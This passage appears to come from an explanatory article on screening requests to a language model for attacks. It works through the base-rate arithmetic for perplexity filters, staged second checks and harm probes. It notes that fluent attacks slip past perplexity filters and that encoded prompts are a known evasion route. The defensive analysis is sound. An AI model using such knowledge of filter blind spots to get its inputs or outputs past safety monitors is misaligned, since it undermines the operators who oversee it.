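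The same signal can still help an operator decide what to check next. Attacks make up 0.1% of all requests but 1.1% of those that the perplexity filter flags. If the operator can thoroughly check 10,000 requests, a random sample would include about 10 attacks, and a sample of flagged requests would include about 112. A false alarm then leads to one extra check, and the user still gets an answer.

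A second check can also make the final decisions much more accurate. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Applied to all one million requests, it would catch 950 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. Applied only to requests that the perplexity filter flagged, it would catch the same 950 attacks with about 89 false alarms, if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check costs 100 times as much to run as the first, the staged system costs about a tenth as much as running the second check on everything.

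These figures depend on the first check catching every attack, which perplexity filters don't do. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks were fluent and the filter missed them all, the second check could catch at most 100. It is therefore risky to send requests to the second check based on uncertainty alone. It makes more sense to also send requests flagged by a low-compute probe for harm, plus a random sample of the rest.

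Combining checks helps most when they make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. A perplexity check might similarly catch unreadable text that other checks miss, since even character entropy detected encoded prompts better than a trained harm score did in Luo and colleagues' tests.
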